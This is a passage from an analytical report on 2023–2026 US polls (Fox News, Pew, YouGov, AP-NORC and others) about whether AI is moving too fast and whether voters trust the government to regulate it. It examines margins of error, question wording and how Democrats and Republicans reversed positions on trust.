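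The word "properly" is also ambiguous. Voters who expect the government to regulate AI too lightly and voters who expect it to regulate too heavily can both answer "not much". The first group is probably larger, since Bevan cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% of respondents were more concerned about too little regulation and 21% about too much. No published question in the January poll separates the two groups, so the 63% can't be taken as a count of people who want stricter rules.

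### Whether confidence has fallen since 2023

The pollsters have now reported results for the confidence question three times. Fox News listed the same answer choices in 2023, from "a great deal" to "none at all", so the results are comparable apart from the switch to conducting some interviews online.

| | April 2023 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Change since 2023 | Simple margin for the change | Margin with a design effect of 1.68 |
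|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or some | 39% | 38% | 36% | −3 | ±4.2 | ±5.5 |
| Not much or none at all | 59% | 62% | 63% | +4 | ±4.3 | ±5.5 |

Neither change is larger than its margin of error, even by the simple formula. Still, FiftyPlusOne wrote that confidence had been decreasing over time, and Draeger (2026) wrote in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, also for RealClearPolling, that Americans increasingly doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. Fox News's description of the doubt as largely consistent since 2023 is safer.

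The evidence that doubt rose is less clear. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by four points or more about 7% of the time, or 16% of the time with a design effect of 1.68. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the real difference between the two samples could be from three to five points, and five would be just outside the simple margin.

Part of the rise comes from a drop in the share with no opinion, from about 2% in Fox News (2023) to 1% in January 2026. Among voters who gave an answer, doubt rose 3.4 points, from 60.2% to 63.6%, which is also within the margin of error.

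Two pieces of evidence suggest that a small decline may be real. Confidence was lower in each poll than in the one before, although three polls would fall in that order by chance about one time in six. Separately, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that doubt among all adults rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

The Fox News samples are too small to show whether a three-point fall is real. Each poll would need about 2,000 respondents for a fall of that size to equal the simple margin of error, and about 4,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

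### How many voters hold both headline views

News reports usually put the 59% and the 63% side by side, which can leave the impression that most voters think AI use is moving too quickly and also doubt that the government can regulate it. The totals don't establish that. When two shares come from the same sample, the share of people who hold both views must lie between two limits:

smallest possible overlap = first share + second share − 100%

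largest possible overlap = the smaller of the two shares

At least 22% of voters (59 + 63 − 100) must have both said "too quickly" and doubted the government. The share could be as high as 59%, if everyone who said "too quickly" also doubted the government. At the minimum, most voters who said "too quickly" would have had some faith in federal regulation.

The true figure is probably somewhere in the middle. If the two opinions were unrelated, 63% of the 59%, or 37% of all voters, would hold both. But voters who held one were probably somewhat more likely to hold the other, since Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" and Trump's strongest supporters were the most confident in the government.

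For half of all voters to hold both views, however, the link would have to be very strong. About 85% of those who said "too quickly" would have to doubt the government, compared with only 32% of everyone else. The Fox News article does not break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other, which would show how many voters hold both views.

Draeger wrote that a large majority of voters believe AI is "moving too fast for the government to properly regulate it", but no question in the poll asked about this. The sentence combines two separate opinions into one, in which the speed of AI is the reason for the government's failure to regulate it.

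Even a voter who holds both views may not connect them. Someone might think AI use is moving too quickly because of its effect on schools, and doubt federal regulation because they distrust Congress on every subject. Slowing AI down would not restore that person's confidence in regulation. If Draeger's version were right, a slower pace would give regulators time to catch up, and confidence should recover. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use the poll to argue for slowing AI.

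Bevan, writing for the same website two weeks earlier, reported the results accurately as two separate findings. The Fox News headline, "Too Fast, Too Unchecked?", is less precise, because the published questions did not ask whether AI was unchecked. A voter can think existing rules are adequate and still doubt that the government will enforce them well.

Blockchain.News' *Latest Fox News Poll Analysis* (2026), which appears to be machine-written, gives the wrong sample size (1,200) and dates (January 28 to February 1). It also includes a figure for support for stricter regulation that Fox News never published.

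### What the pollsters did not ask

The pace question was about AI in general. Respondents may have been thinking of chatbots, fake videos, software that screens job applicants, data centers or weapons, and some may have wanted one of these to slow down and another to speed up. Fox News published no follow-up question that would show which uses the 59% meant.

In the same poll, 59% of voters also said ICE was too aggressive in deporting illegal immigrants. The pollsters then asked those voters why. Fox News reported that 44% of them thought ICE was using too much force, 23% thought it was targeting the wrong people and 29% said both. Without that follow-up question, a reader could have attributed the whole 59% to any one of those complaints.

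The pollsters also did not ask what should happen next. Voters can think AI is moving too fast without expecting anyone to stop it. Those who do want it to slow down might want a law, restraint by the companies, or more caution from employers and schools. Voters' low confidence in federal regulation is a reason not to assume that everyone in this group wants Washington to act.

The published results also don't show how much the pace of AI matters to voters compared with other issues, but another question in the same interviews offers a hint. When asked to name Trump's top priority in their own words, 19% of voters said the economy or jobs and 17% said inflation or prices. Fox News sorted the replies into 19 named categories, none of them about AI. Any reply that mentioned AI would be among the 5% listed as "other", unless the pollsters counted it under a broader heading such as jobs.

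Finally, the pace question did not ask voters to weigh a slower pace against cheaper services, medical discoveries or the competition with China that the December question had mentioned. Tradeoffs can change answers a great deal. In a Politico poll that Draeger cites, 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area, but support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. Some of the 59% might likewise accept the current pace if slowing down had drawbacks, but the January poll can't be used to estimate how many.

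## How Democrats and Republicans changed places on trust in federal AI regulation

The share of voters with confidence in federal AI regulation has hardly changed since 2023, but the parties have switched positions. Democrats were much more confident than Republicans under President Biden, and Republicans are now more confident than Democrats under President Trump.

### The reversal in the Fox News polls

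In April 2023, Fox News found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had a great deal or some confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. The gap was slightly wider between Biden voters (51%) and Trump voters (28%).

In June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, Fox News found that 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were confident in federal AI regulation. Independents were the least confident, at 25%.

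Trust in federal AI regulation had risen 21 points among Republicans and fallen 20 among Democrats. If each poll included about 400 voters from each party, the simple margin of error for these changes is 6.7 points, or 8.6 with a design effect of 1.68, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The switch to part-online interviewing isn't a plausible explanation either, because if it made people sound more or less confident, it should have moved both parties in the same direction.

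Fox News gives no January 2026 figures for the parties as a whole, but the groups it names as having majority confidence, such as Republican men (55%), were all on the political right. The share of Democrats who were confident can be roughly estimated from the overall figure of 36%. The sample was 43% Republican, 41% Democratic and 16% neither. If half of the Republicans and a quarter of those in neither party were confident, about 26% of Democrats were too. That is close to the June figure, so the reversal had probably lasted.

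### Pew's larger survey

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence because its sample is five times as large. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, three weeks after the Fox News poll.

The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a probability-based panel. Pew Research Center recruits members by mailing letters to a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household it selects the adult with the next birthday, so that the person most interested in surveys can't simply volunteer. Nearly all members answer online, but Pew interviewed 189 by telephone.

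Pew invited 5,854 panel members to this survey, and 87% took part. The response rate is only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew therefore depends heavily on weighting to make the sample representative, and unlike Fox News it includes party among its weights. Its margin of error of ±1.6 points accounts for the weighting. The simple formula would give ±1.4 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4.

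Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate the use of AI "effectively". It had asked the same question in August 2024, when Biden was president. The table shows the share who answered "not too much" or "none". Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

| | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
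| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |

If the 2024 sample was about as large, the margin of error for each party's change is roughly 3 points, and both changes are much larger than that. Pew had recorded each member's party in an earlier survey, so the AI questions could not have influenced which party people named.

The full answers in Pew Research Center's topline (2026) show that doubt became stronger as well as more common. The share answering "not too much" was 41% in both years, while "none" rose from 21% to 26%. The share who were not sure fell from 9% to 7%, but that doesn't account for the rise, because doubt still went up by nearly five points among people who gave an opinion.

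### How the shifts cancel in the national total

Each party affects the national figure in proportion to its size:

change in the total ≈ (Republican share × Republican change) + (Democratic share × Democratic change)

Between April 2023 and June 2025, confidence in federal AI regulation rose 21 points among Republicans and fell 20 points among Democrats. Each party made up about 42% of voters in the Fox News polls, so the Republican shift added about 8.8 points to the overall share who were confident (0.42 × 21) and the Democratic shift subtracted about 8.4 (0.42 × 20). The two shifts nearly canceled out, and the overall share fell one point, from 39% to 38%.

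In the Pew survey, the opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats only partly cancel. Republicans and leaners were 46% of adults, and Democrats and leaners were 49%. If those shares were similar in 2024, the shift among Republicans lowered national doubt by 4.1 points and the shift among Democrats raised it by 9.8, for a net rise of 5.7. Rounding and the few adults who lean toward neither party can explain why the published rise was 5 points. The national figure shows this slight rise but not the rise among Democrats, which was four times as large.

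Republicans' trust moved in the same direction in both pollsters' surveys, but by 21 points in Fox News's and 9 in Pew's. The surveys started and finished at different times, Pew included unregistered adults, and Pew offered more answers, including "quite a bit" and "not sure". Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but the published figures don't show which did.

### Trust and the president's party

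The reversal most likely happened because people trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. Political scientists call this the president-in-power effect and have found it in surveys unrelated to AI.

Morisi, Jost and Singh (2019) measured the effect in *An Asymmetrical "President-in-Power" Effect*, using two academic surveys that go back to the 1970s. The General Social Survey measures how much confidence people have in those running the executive branch of the federal government. The American National Election Studies measure how often people trust the federal government to do what is right. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 (least trust) to 1 (most trust) and compared each party's average under its own presidents with its average under the other party's, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, race, religion, region and year.

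| Average trust, 0 to 1 | Other party's president | Own party's president | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: Republicans | 0.33 | 0.55 | +0.22 |
| General Social Survey: Democrats | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Election Studies: Republicans | 0.40 | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| Election Studies: Democrats | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |

The General Social Survey offers three answers, so moving up one answer adds 0.5. A difference of 0.22 would result if 44% of Republicans moved up one answer.

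These results come from about 33,000 respondents in one survey and 29,000 in the other. Each survey questioned different people each time, so a slow change in society could be mistaken for an effect of the presidency. Morisi and colleagues therefore also compared only the surveys taken just before and after the White House changed parties, this time grouping people by ideology. In the General Social Survey, conservatives' trust still rose by 0.17 when their own side took the presidency, and liberals' trust rose by 0.05.

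In this older research, Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats, but on AI the Democratic shift was as large as the Republican one in the Fox News polls and twice as large in Pew's. Morisi (2019), in *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents*, suggested that Republican politicians had become more extreme and that conservatives were more loyal to their own side. *Origin of (a)symmetry* (2025), however, reports that the effect has grown steadily since 1974, and faster among Democrats. Highly educated people show a stronger effect, and they have moved to the left.

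Democrats and Republicans also changed places on trust in government as a whole at about the same time as they did on AI regulation. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) found that overall trust in September 2025 was statistically similar to a year earlier. But Republicans' trust in the executive branch had risen 83 points, to 92%, while only 4% of Democrats still trusted it. Independents were closer to the party out of power in both years, as they were on AI in June 2025.

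Democrats also moved further than Republicans on Pew's general question about trusting the government in Washington to do what is right most of the time. *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025) reports that 26% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats trusted the government in late 2025, and that the Republican share was up 15 points from 11% under Biden. The Democratic share was down roughly 26 points from about 35% in May 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* (2025).

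Other surveys differ on which party moved more. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) found that trust in government fell only eight points among Democrats, from 39% to 31%. Republican trust rose from 10% to 42% in the same survey, according to E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds* (2025). The larger Democratic shift on AI therefore doesn't reliably show that Democrats were reacting to AI in particular.

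The speed of the change also suggests that voters were responding to who was in power. On Pew's general question, trust among liberal Democrats fell from 33% in May 2024 to 14% in early February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump took office, while trust among conservative Republicans rose from 7% to 19%. Some of the change may have come earlier. PsyPost's *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* describes a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly around the election. Democratic supporters reported lower trust in institutions as the results came in, more than two months before Trump could change any policy.

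The pattern also appears outside the United States. In a survey of many countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that people's trust in their own country to regulate AI was often related to their party or their support for the governing coalition.

### Whether voters were judging AI policy

Voters could also have changed their minds because AI policy changed. The Washington Times (2026) describes the Trump administration as focused on deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness, and as reversing earlier federal oversight. Even without party loyalty, Democrats who wanted that oversight had a good reason to lose confidence, and Republicans who had found it excessive had a good reason to gain some.

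Views of AI companies offer a way to compare the two explanations, because the president doesn't run those companies. If people were reacting only to who held office, their confidence in the companies should have stayed about the same. Pew Research Center asked in both years how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
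|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| AI companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Each party's confidence in the companies shifted in the same direction as its confidence in the government, although the national total for doubt about the companies stayed at 59%. The parties were almost level on companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans, a swing of 13 points. On the government, Democrats went from 16 points less doubtful than Republicans to 13 points more, a swing of 29 points.

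Republican doubt fell by nearly as much about companies (7 points) as about the government (9 points), so Republicans may have become more comfortable generally with AI and the people in charge of it. Democratic doubt rose by 6 points about companies and 20 about the government, so most of the Democratic change was about the government.

The parties also moved in opposite directions on general concern about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%. That is a 14-point swing between the parties, about the same size as the one on companies.

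The president-in-power effect doesn't fully explain these figures, but that doesn't mean voters were judging AI policy. Partisanship may also have affected views of the companies. Morning Consult's *How Trust in America's Institutions Is Shifting in 2025* (2025) found Republicans 15 points more likely than Democrats to trust corporate America, a record gap in its tracking. The Democrats' lead in trusting Silicon Valley had shrunk from 15 points in 2023 to 4. The parties were moving apart on business in general, including companies with little connection to AI.

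The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) provides more direct evidence that policy mattered to some voters. It reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But partisanship could also have affected these answers, since the question involves judging the government's record.

The timing fits the policy explanation less well. In a survey of 3,605 adults in late March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The survey came before the Senate voted on the moratorium on state AI laws and long before Trump's December order against such laws. Some deregulation had begun, but most people had probably heard little about it. Pew had no earlier result for this question, so the March figures show a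 gap between the parties but can't show whether it had changed.

Party loyalty probably explains most of the shift that was specific to the government, and changing views of AI and the technology industry explain a smaller part. A change of party in the White House in January 2029 would test this better. If Democrats regained confidence within weeks, before the new president had acted on AI, policy would be a very unlikely explanation.

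### What the confidence question measures

In 2023 the pollster Daron Shaw attributed voters' low confidence in federal AI regulation to their opinion of both the technology and the country's leaders. Democrats and Republicans have seen the same technology since then, so the change of leaders is the likelier reason their confidence moved in opposite directions.

Who is president doesn't explain why confidence is so low. In both of Pew's surveys, most people in the president's own party had little or no confidence (54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump). By comparison, Gallup finds that an average of 71% of the president's supporters this decade have trusted the government to handle domestic problems. The comparison is loose because the questions offer different answer choices, but it suggests that many people doubt the government on AI even when they like the president,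 so Shaw was probably right on both counts.

Fox News asks voters how confident they are in the government's ability to regulate AI. Ability in the ordinary sense depends on expert staff, legal powers and money, and it cannot have risen and fallen at the same time. Since the two parties' confidence moved in opposite directions, Republicans and Democrats must have been answering partly about something else, perhaps the government's willingness to regulate AI or the people in office.

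The parties may have changed places because voters were judging the government's willingness to regulate. A government that deregulates can gain the trust of voters who want light rules and lose the trust of those who want strict ones, and both groups would be judging it accurately by their own standards.

Many voters also seem to equate the government with the president. In early 2025, Pew Research Center found that 72% of Democrats had confidence in career federal employees, compared with 38% of Republicans. Those employees would do much of the daily work of regulating AI. If voters had been thinking of them when answering the AI question, Democrats should have been the more confident party in 2025 and 2026.

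An experiment by Druckman, Klar and colleagues found this kind of substitution during the COVID-19 pandemic. They studied whether people rated the country's response differently from Trump's. According to PoliSciData's *Affective Polarization Turns 'The Country' Into 'Trump' in COVID Ratings*, those who strongly disliked the other party did not separate the two.

Using Gallup's daily surveys, *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* found that questions about society were the most likely to produce partisan answers, and that questions about personal finances were less likely to. If that pattern holds for AI, party should have less effect on answers to the January question about whether AI had helped or harmed voters personally than on answers to the confidence question.

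Partisan survey answers can be sincere. Some researchers suspect that people use surveys to support their party. Republicans, for example, might say under a Republican president that things are going better than they believe. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes research that did not find this to be the cause of the parties' changed views of the economy after the 2024 election. A Democrat who lost confidence in federal AI regulation when Trump took office may well be sincere too, and would probably regain that confidence under a Democratic president.

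### Wanting rules while doubting the regulator

Many voters have wanted AI regulated while doubting the government's ability to do it. In April 2023, 71% of Republicans told Fox News that federal regulation of AI was important, but 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do it properly. At least 38% of Republicans (71 + 67 − 100) therefore held both views, as did at least 35% of all voters.

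A voter can consistently want the government to regulate AI and have little confidence that it will do so well, just as someone can want a city to repair its roads and expect it to do the job badly.

Many Democrats who doubted Washington's ability to regulate AI evidently did not think the task was impossible. In the March 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop describe, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 18 points more than trusted the United States. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

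Distrust of federal officials can also lead people to want very different things. Some may prefer no new rules for those officials to enforce. Others may want Congress to write detailed laws that leave officials little discretion, or may want the courts or the states to take over. The states have an advantage because trust in them depends less on who is president. In September 2025, Gallup found that 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trusted their state's government to handle state problems.

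## What other polls found about the speed of AI from February to October 2026

Pew Research Center, the Economist/YouGov poll and AP-NORC all asked Americans about the speed of AI later in 2026. Each time, between 63% and 71% said AI was moving too quickly, compared with 59% in the January Fox News poll. Much of the variation comes from how the pollsters worded the question and which answers they offered.

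### Four later results

Pew Research Center was the first to ask, in the same February survey that showed Democrats and Republicans had switched positions on trust in regulation. It found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Pew's report rounds the 63% up to "roughly two-thirds", which makes the gap with the Fox result look larger than it was.

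The weekly poll that YouGov conducts for *The Economist* asked about the pace of AI twice in three weeks, in different words. In the May 9–11 poll, 71% of adult citizens thought AI was moving too fast (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). In the May 29–June 1 poll, 65% did (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). YouGov (2026) selects its respondents from an opt-in panel and chooses them to resemble the population. Its margin of error therefore assumes that these volunteers behave like a random sample.

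In an AP-NORC poll taken in September, six weeks before the midterms, 64% of adults said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 members of its probability-based panel, AmeriSpeak, online and by telephone. The panel misses some newly built homes and people whose only address is a P.O. box (AP-NORC, 2026). The September poll's margin of error of ±2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9, the same as in AP-NORC's January poll.

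The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion. For Pew, that means dividing 63 by 84, the total for the three substantive answers.

| Poll | Question | Sample | Too quickly | Right pace | Too slowly | No opinion | Too quickly, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, Jan 23–26 | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? (paraphrase) | 1,005 registered voters, three-quarters by phone | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
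| Pew Research Center, Feb 17–23 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 5,119 adults, mostly online | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 1,549 adult citizens, online | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–Jun 1 | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,604 adult citizens, online | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
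| AP-NORC, Sep 24–28, from Labow | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? (paraphrase) | 2,140 adults, online and by phone | 64% | About 25% | 8% | About 3% | About 66% |

### What happens when people can say they are unsure

The share of respondents with no opinion depends mostly on whether the poll offers that option. Pew Research Center's questionnaire shows "not sure" on the screen below the other answers, and its telephone interviewers finish the list with "Or are you not sure?" The late May Economist/YouGov poll also listed "don't know", but the early May poll listed only the three substantive answers. Fox's interviewers apparently accept "don't know" but do not offer it.

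The two polls in which many people were unsure also had the lowest shares saying AI was moving at the right pace, at 19% and 22%. In the other three, that share was between about 25% and 33%. This may be because some people without a view choose the middle answer, which commits them to little, when they can't answer "not sure".

Pew had 14 points more people with no opinion than Fox did, and 14 points fewer who thought the pace was right. The first difference could explain the second, but the match could also be a coincidence, because the two surveys differed in many other ways.

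The two May polls are a better test because YouGov conducted both with the same kind of sample. The later poll offered "don't know" as an answer, and 12% chose it. The share saying AI was moving too fast was six points lower than in the earlier poll, the share choosing the right pace was five points lower, and the share saying too slowly was one point lower. The first two differences are larger than their margins of error, which are about 4.6 and 4.3 points if the design effect is 2, as the published margins imply.

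If the option to say "don't know" caused the whole change, about half of the people without a view had previously said "too fast" and about 40% had chosen the middle answer, compared with a quarter of people with a view.

The test is imperfect because YouGov changed other things too. The late May question asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly", and mentioned the right pace only in the list of answers. That wording could have drawn people away from the middle even without a "don't know" option. YouGov had also just asked respondents whether AI could reason better than humans, and 43% had said it was worse. Thinking about AI's weaknesses may have made its progress seem less alarming.

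Still, the May results give a rough idea of what Pew would have found without a "not sure" option. Dividing Pew's 16% in the same proportions would add 8 points to "too quickly", 7 to "right pace" and 1 to "too slowly". The totals would then be 71%, 26% and 3%, almost identical to the early May poll. Because Pew recruits its panel at random, this agreement also suggests that YouGov's use of volunteers did not distort this result much.

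### Why fewer people said "too quickly" in January

The same adjustment makes the Fox result harder to explain, because it widens the gap between Fox and Pew from four points (59% against 63%) to about 12. A four-point gap could be due to chance if Fox's design effect is as large as Annenberg's, but a 12-point gap is too large for that. Something other than the treatment of unsure people must have lowered Fox's January figure.

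One possibility is that Fox interviewed only registered voters. In both May polls, 26% of YouGov's adult citizens were not registered, which makes it possible to calculate how different those people would have to be:

result among all = (registered share × result among registered) + (unregistered share × result among unregistered)

Registration may explain part of the gap between the 71% for everyone and the 60% for registered voters, but it cannot explain all of it. If it did, an impossible 102% of unregistered citizens would have to think AI was moving too fast. Even if Fox's sample had understated the true figure by three points, the share would have to be 94%.

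Another possibility is that people sound less worried when they speak to an interviewer. If January's online respondents had answered like YouGov's respondents in early May, only about 56% of phone respondents could have said "too quickly", 15 points fewer than online. When Fox News switched to part-online interviewing, an effect that large would have raised measured concern about other issues by nearly four points, but the increases were three points at most. The interview method probably has some effect, but less than 15 points.

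The questions were also worded differently. Fox asked about the use of AI, while Pew and YouGov asked whether AI was "advancing", and some people may find wider use easier to accept than more capable systems. Wording probably explains a good part of the gap, and differences in population and method a smaller part.

The polls also differ in the share of people who said "too slowly", which was 6% in the Fox News poll and 8% in AP-NORC's, but only 1% or 2% in the others. These differences are small but larger than chance would produce. Fox and AP-NORC both asked about AI in the United States, whereas the Pew and YouGov questions named no country. Naming the country may lead some people to compare it with China and say "too slowly" when they mean "more slowly than our rivals".

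This would also explain most of the difference between AP-NORC and the adjusted Pew result. In both, about 25% said the pace was right, but in AP-NORC the share saying "too quickly" was seven points lower and the share saying "too slowly" was five points higher. Both organizations use probability-based panels of all adults, so differences in population or recruitment are unlikely causes. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the surveys.

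### Surprise at the pace and pressure to keep up

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of adults thought AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% slower. Interviewers surveyed 1,397 adults by phone on March 19–23. The question measured surprise at the pace of AI rather than objection to it, and a person can feel either without the other.

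In Pew's survey a month earlier, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly. If opinion did not change between the two months, at least 12% of adults thought the pace was too quick but were not surprised by it. The true share is probably larger, since some of the people who were surprised must have been pleased or indifferent.

Women were more likely than men to say AI was moving faster than they had expected, by 56% to 45%. They were also more likely to say the use of AI was moving too quickly in the January Fox News poll. The share who said AI was moving faster than expected hardly differed by generation. It was 54% among both Quinnipiac University's youngest respondents, born from 1997 to 2008, and those born from 1946 to 1964. Older people were more likely than younger ones to call the pace too fast in the January Fox poll and the early May YouGov poll, so their objection seems to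 come from something other than surprise at the pace.

Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that in a March Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that the development of AI needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advancement. If Ipsos put both statements to the whole sample, at least 42% of respondents (66 + 76 − 100) agreed with both.

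An office worker who wishes AI would develop more slowly may still take a course in it, because learning it is the part the worker can control. The Ipsos result is a reason not to assume that everyone who says "too fast" avoids AI.

The exact percentages are less reliable. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, whatever the subject, which may have raised both figures. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants strict AI rules, says in its compilation that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". That goes well beyond the Ipsos finding, because a person who wants development to slow down does not necessarily oppose it.

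### The choice between caution and speed

The Fox poll of December 2025 found an even larger majority, with 80% choosing careful development over rapid advancement. This figure is higher than January's 59% mainly because the December question had no middle answer. The third of voters who said in January that the pace was about right would have had to choose one of the two options in December.

If the people who were content with the way things were going had split about 21 to 12 in favor of caution, January's totals would have turned into December's without anyone changing their mind. That split is believable for such a group.

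Fox News also included reasons in its December answer choices, citing potential risks on one side and China on the other. Mentioning risks reminds people of what could go wrong, and mentioning China gives them a reason to accept those risks. A single poll can't show how strongly each reason pushed people toward opposite answers.

A comparison with January suggests that the argument about China had some effect. If voters in the middle had split like the other January voters, roughly ten to one, about 9% of the whole sample would have chosen speed in December, but 19% did. Some of the difference must come from the middle group, because people who are happy with a fast pace are more likely than others to want it to continue.

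Other polls fit this explanation. Public Citizen cites an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, in which 5% of adults wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". That answer gives no reason for speed, and its share was 14 points lower than that of Fox's answer about China. The polls' other answer options also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China alone.

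National rivalry does not seem to persuade most people to favor faster AI development, however the question presents it. In a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, also cited by Public Citizen, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach in that question included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents also had a security reason to choose it. Even so, the result is close to Fox's 80%.

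### Why young adults favor caution but object less to the pace

In December, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than average to choose careful development. In January, it found them less likely than voters aged 65 and over to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Both polls included only about 100 voters under 30, so either result could be partly due to chance. The two findings also compare young voters with different groups.

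Larger surveys also found that young adults were less likely to say AI was moving too fast but more worried about jobs. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. The 15-point gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about 10 points given roughly 310 people in the younger group and 360 in the older one. But 60% of the younger group were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on, compared with 51% of all adults.

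Pew Research Center also found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% of the youngest generation thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

Young people therefore expect more harm from AI but object less to its speed. The most likely reason is that they think of different things when asked about pace and about risk. They use AI more than older people do, and nearly half of the voters under 30 in the January poll said it had helped them, so its spread may seem normal or welcome to them. The December question was about policy and mentioned risks, which young people have more reason to think about because most of their working lives are ahead of them.

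In the early May poll, a third of adults under 30 said AI was moving at the right pace, the highest share of any age group. The December question offered no such middle answer. A young voter who held that view could still have chosen careful development without contradiction, because they might want companies to keep their present speed but take more care.

### The gap between Democrats and Republicans

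Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, but the size of the gap varies by poll. YouGov found a five-point gap in late May, while Labow reports a 22-point gap in September.

| Said AI was moving too quickly | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, May 29–Jun 1 | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
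| AP-NORC, Sep 24–28, from Labow | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |

With about 500 respondents in each party, the YouGov polls have a margin of error of roughly 8 points for the gap between the parties. In late May the true gap could have been from nothing to 13 points. If each party made up about 40% of AP-NORC's sample, its margin for the gap is about 6 points, so the true gap in September was probably between 16 and 28 points. Chance alone does not explain why the two pollsters differ so much.

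Nearly all of the difference comes from Republicans. The Democratic figures are similar in all three polls, but the Republican figure in September was at least 12 points below both May figures. Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI's progress over the summer. They may also have reacted to the wording, since a question about AI in the United States can sound like a question about how the country is doing under a Republican president.

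In the late May poll, independents were the least likely to say AI was advancing too quickly, at 59%, because more of them were unsure. Just 19% said the pace was right, so about one in five must have had no opinion, compared with fewer than one in ten Democrats or Republicans. Among people who gave an opinion, about 77% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 69% of Republicans said "too quickly."

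In all three polls, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The smallest majority was 54%, in September, and with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, the true share could be just under half.

### Whether the view became more common during 2026

No two of the five polls used the same question, so the differences between their results do not reliably measure changes in opinion. In date order, the results are 59%, 63%, 71%, 65% and 64%, which rise until early May and then fall. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 60%, 75%, 71%, 74% and about 66%, which show no consistent trend.

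The strongest evidence for a rise comes from comparing the first poll, by Fox in January, with the last, by AP-NORC in September. Both pollsters asked about AI in the United States, and few people in either poll gave no opinion. The share saying "too quickly" was five points higher in the AP-NORC poll. That is barely outside the margin of error for the difference, which is 4.2 points using the simple formula for Fox, or 4.9 using Annenberg's design effect. The increase could also have come from either of two differences in method, because AP-NORC included unregistered adults and asked about the development of AI rather than its use.

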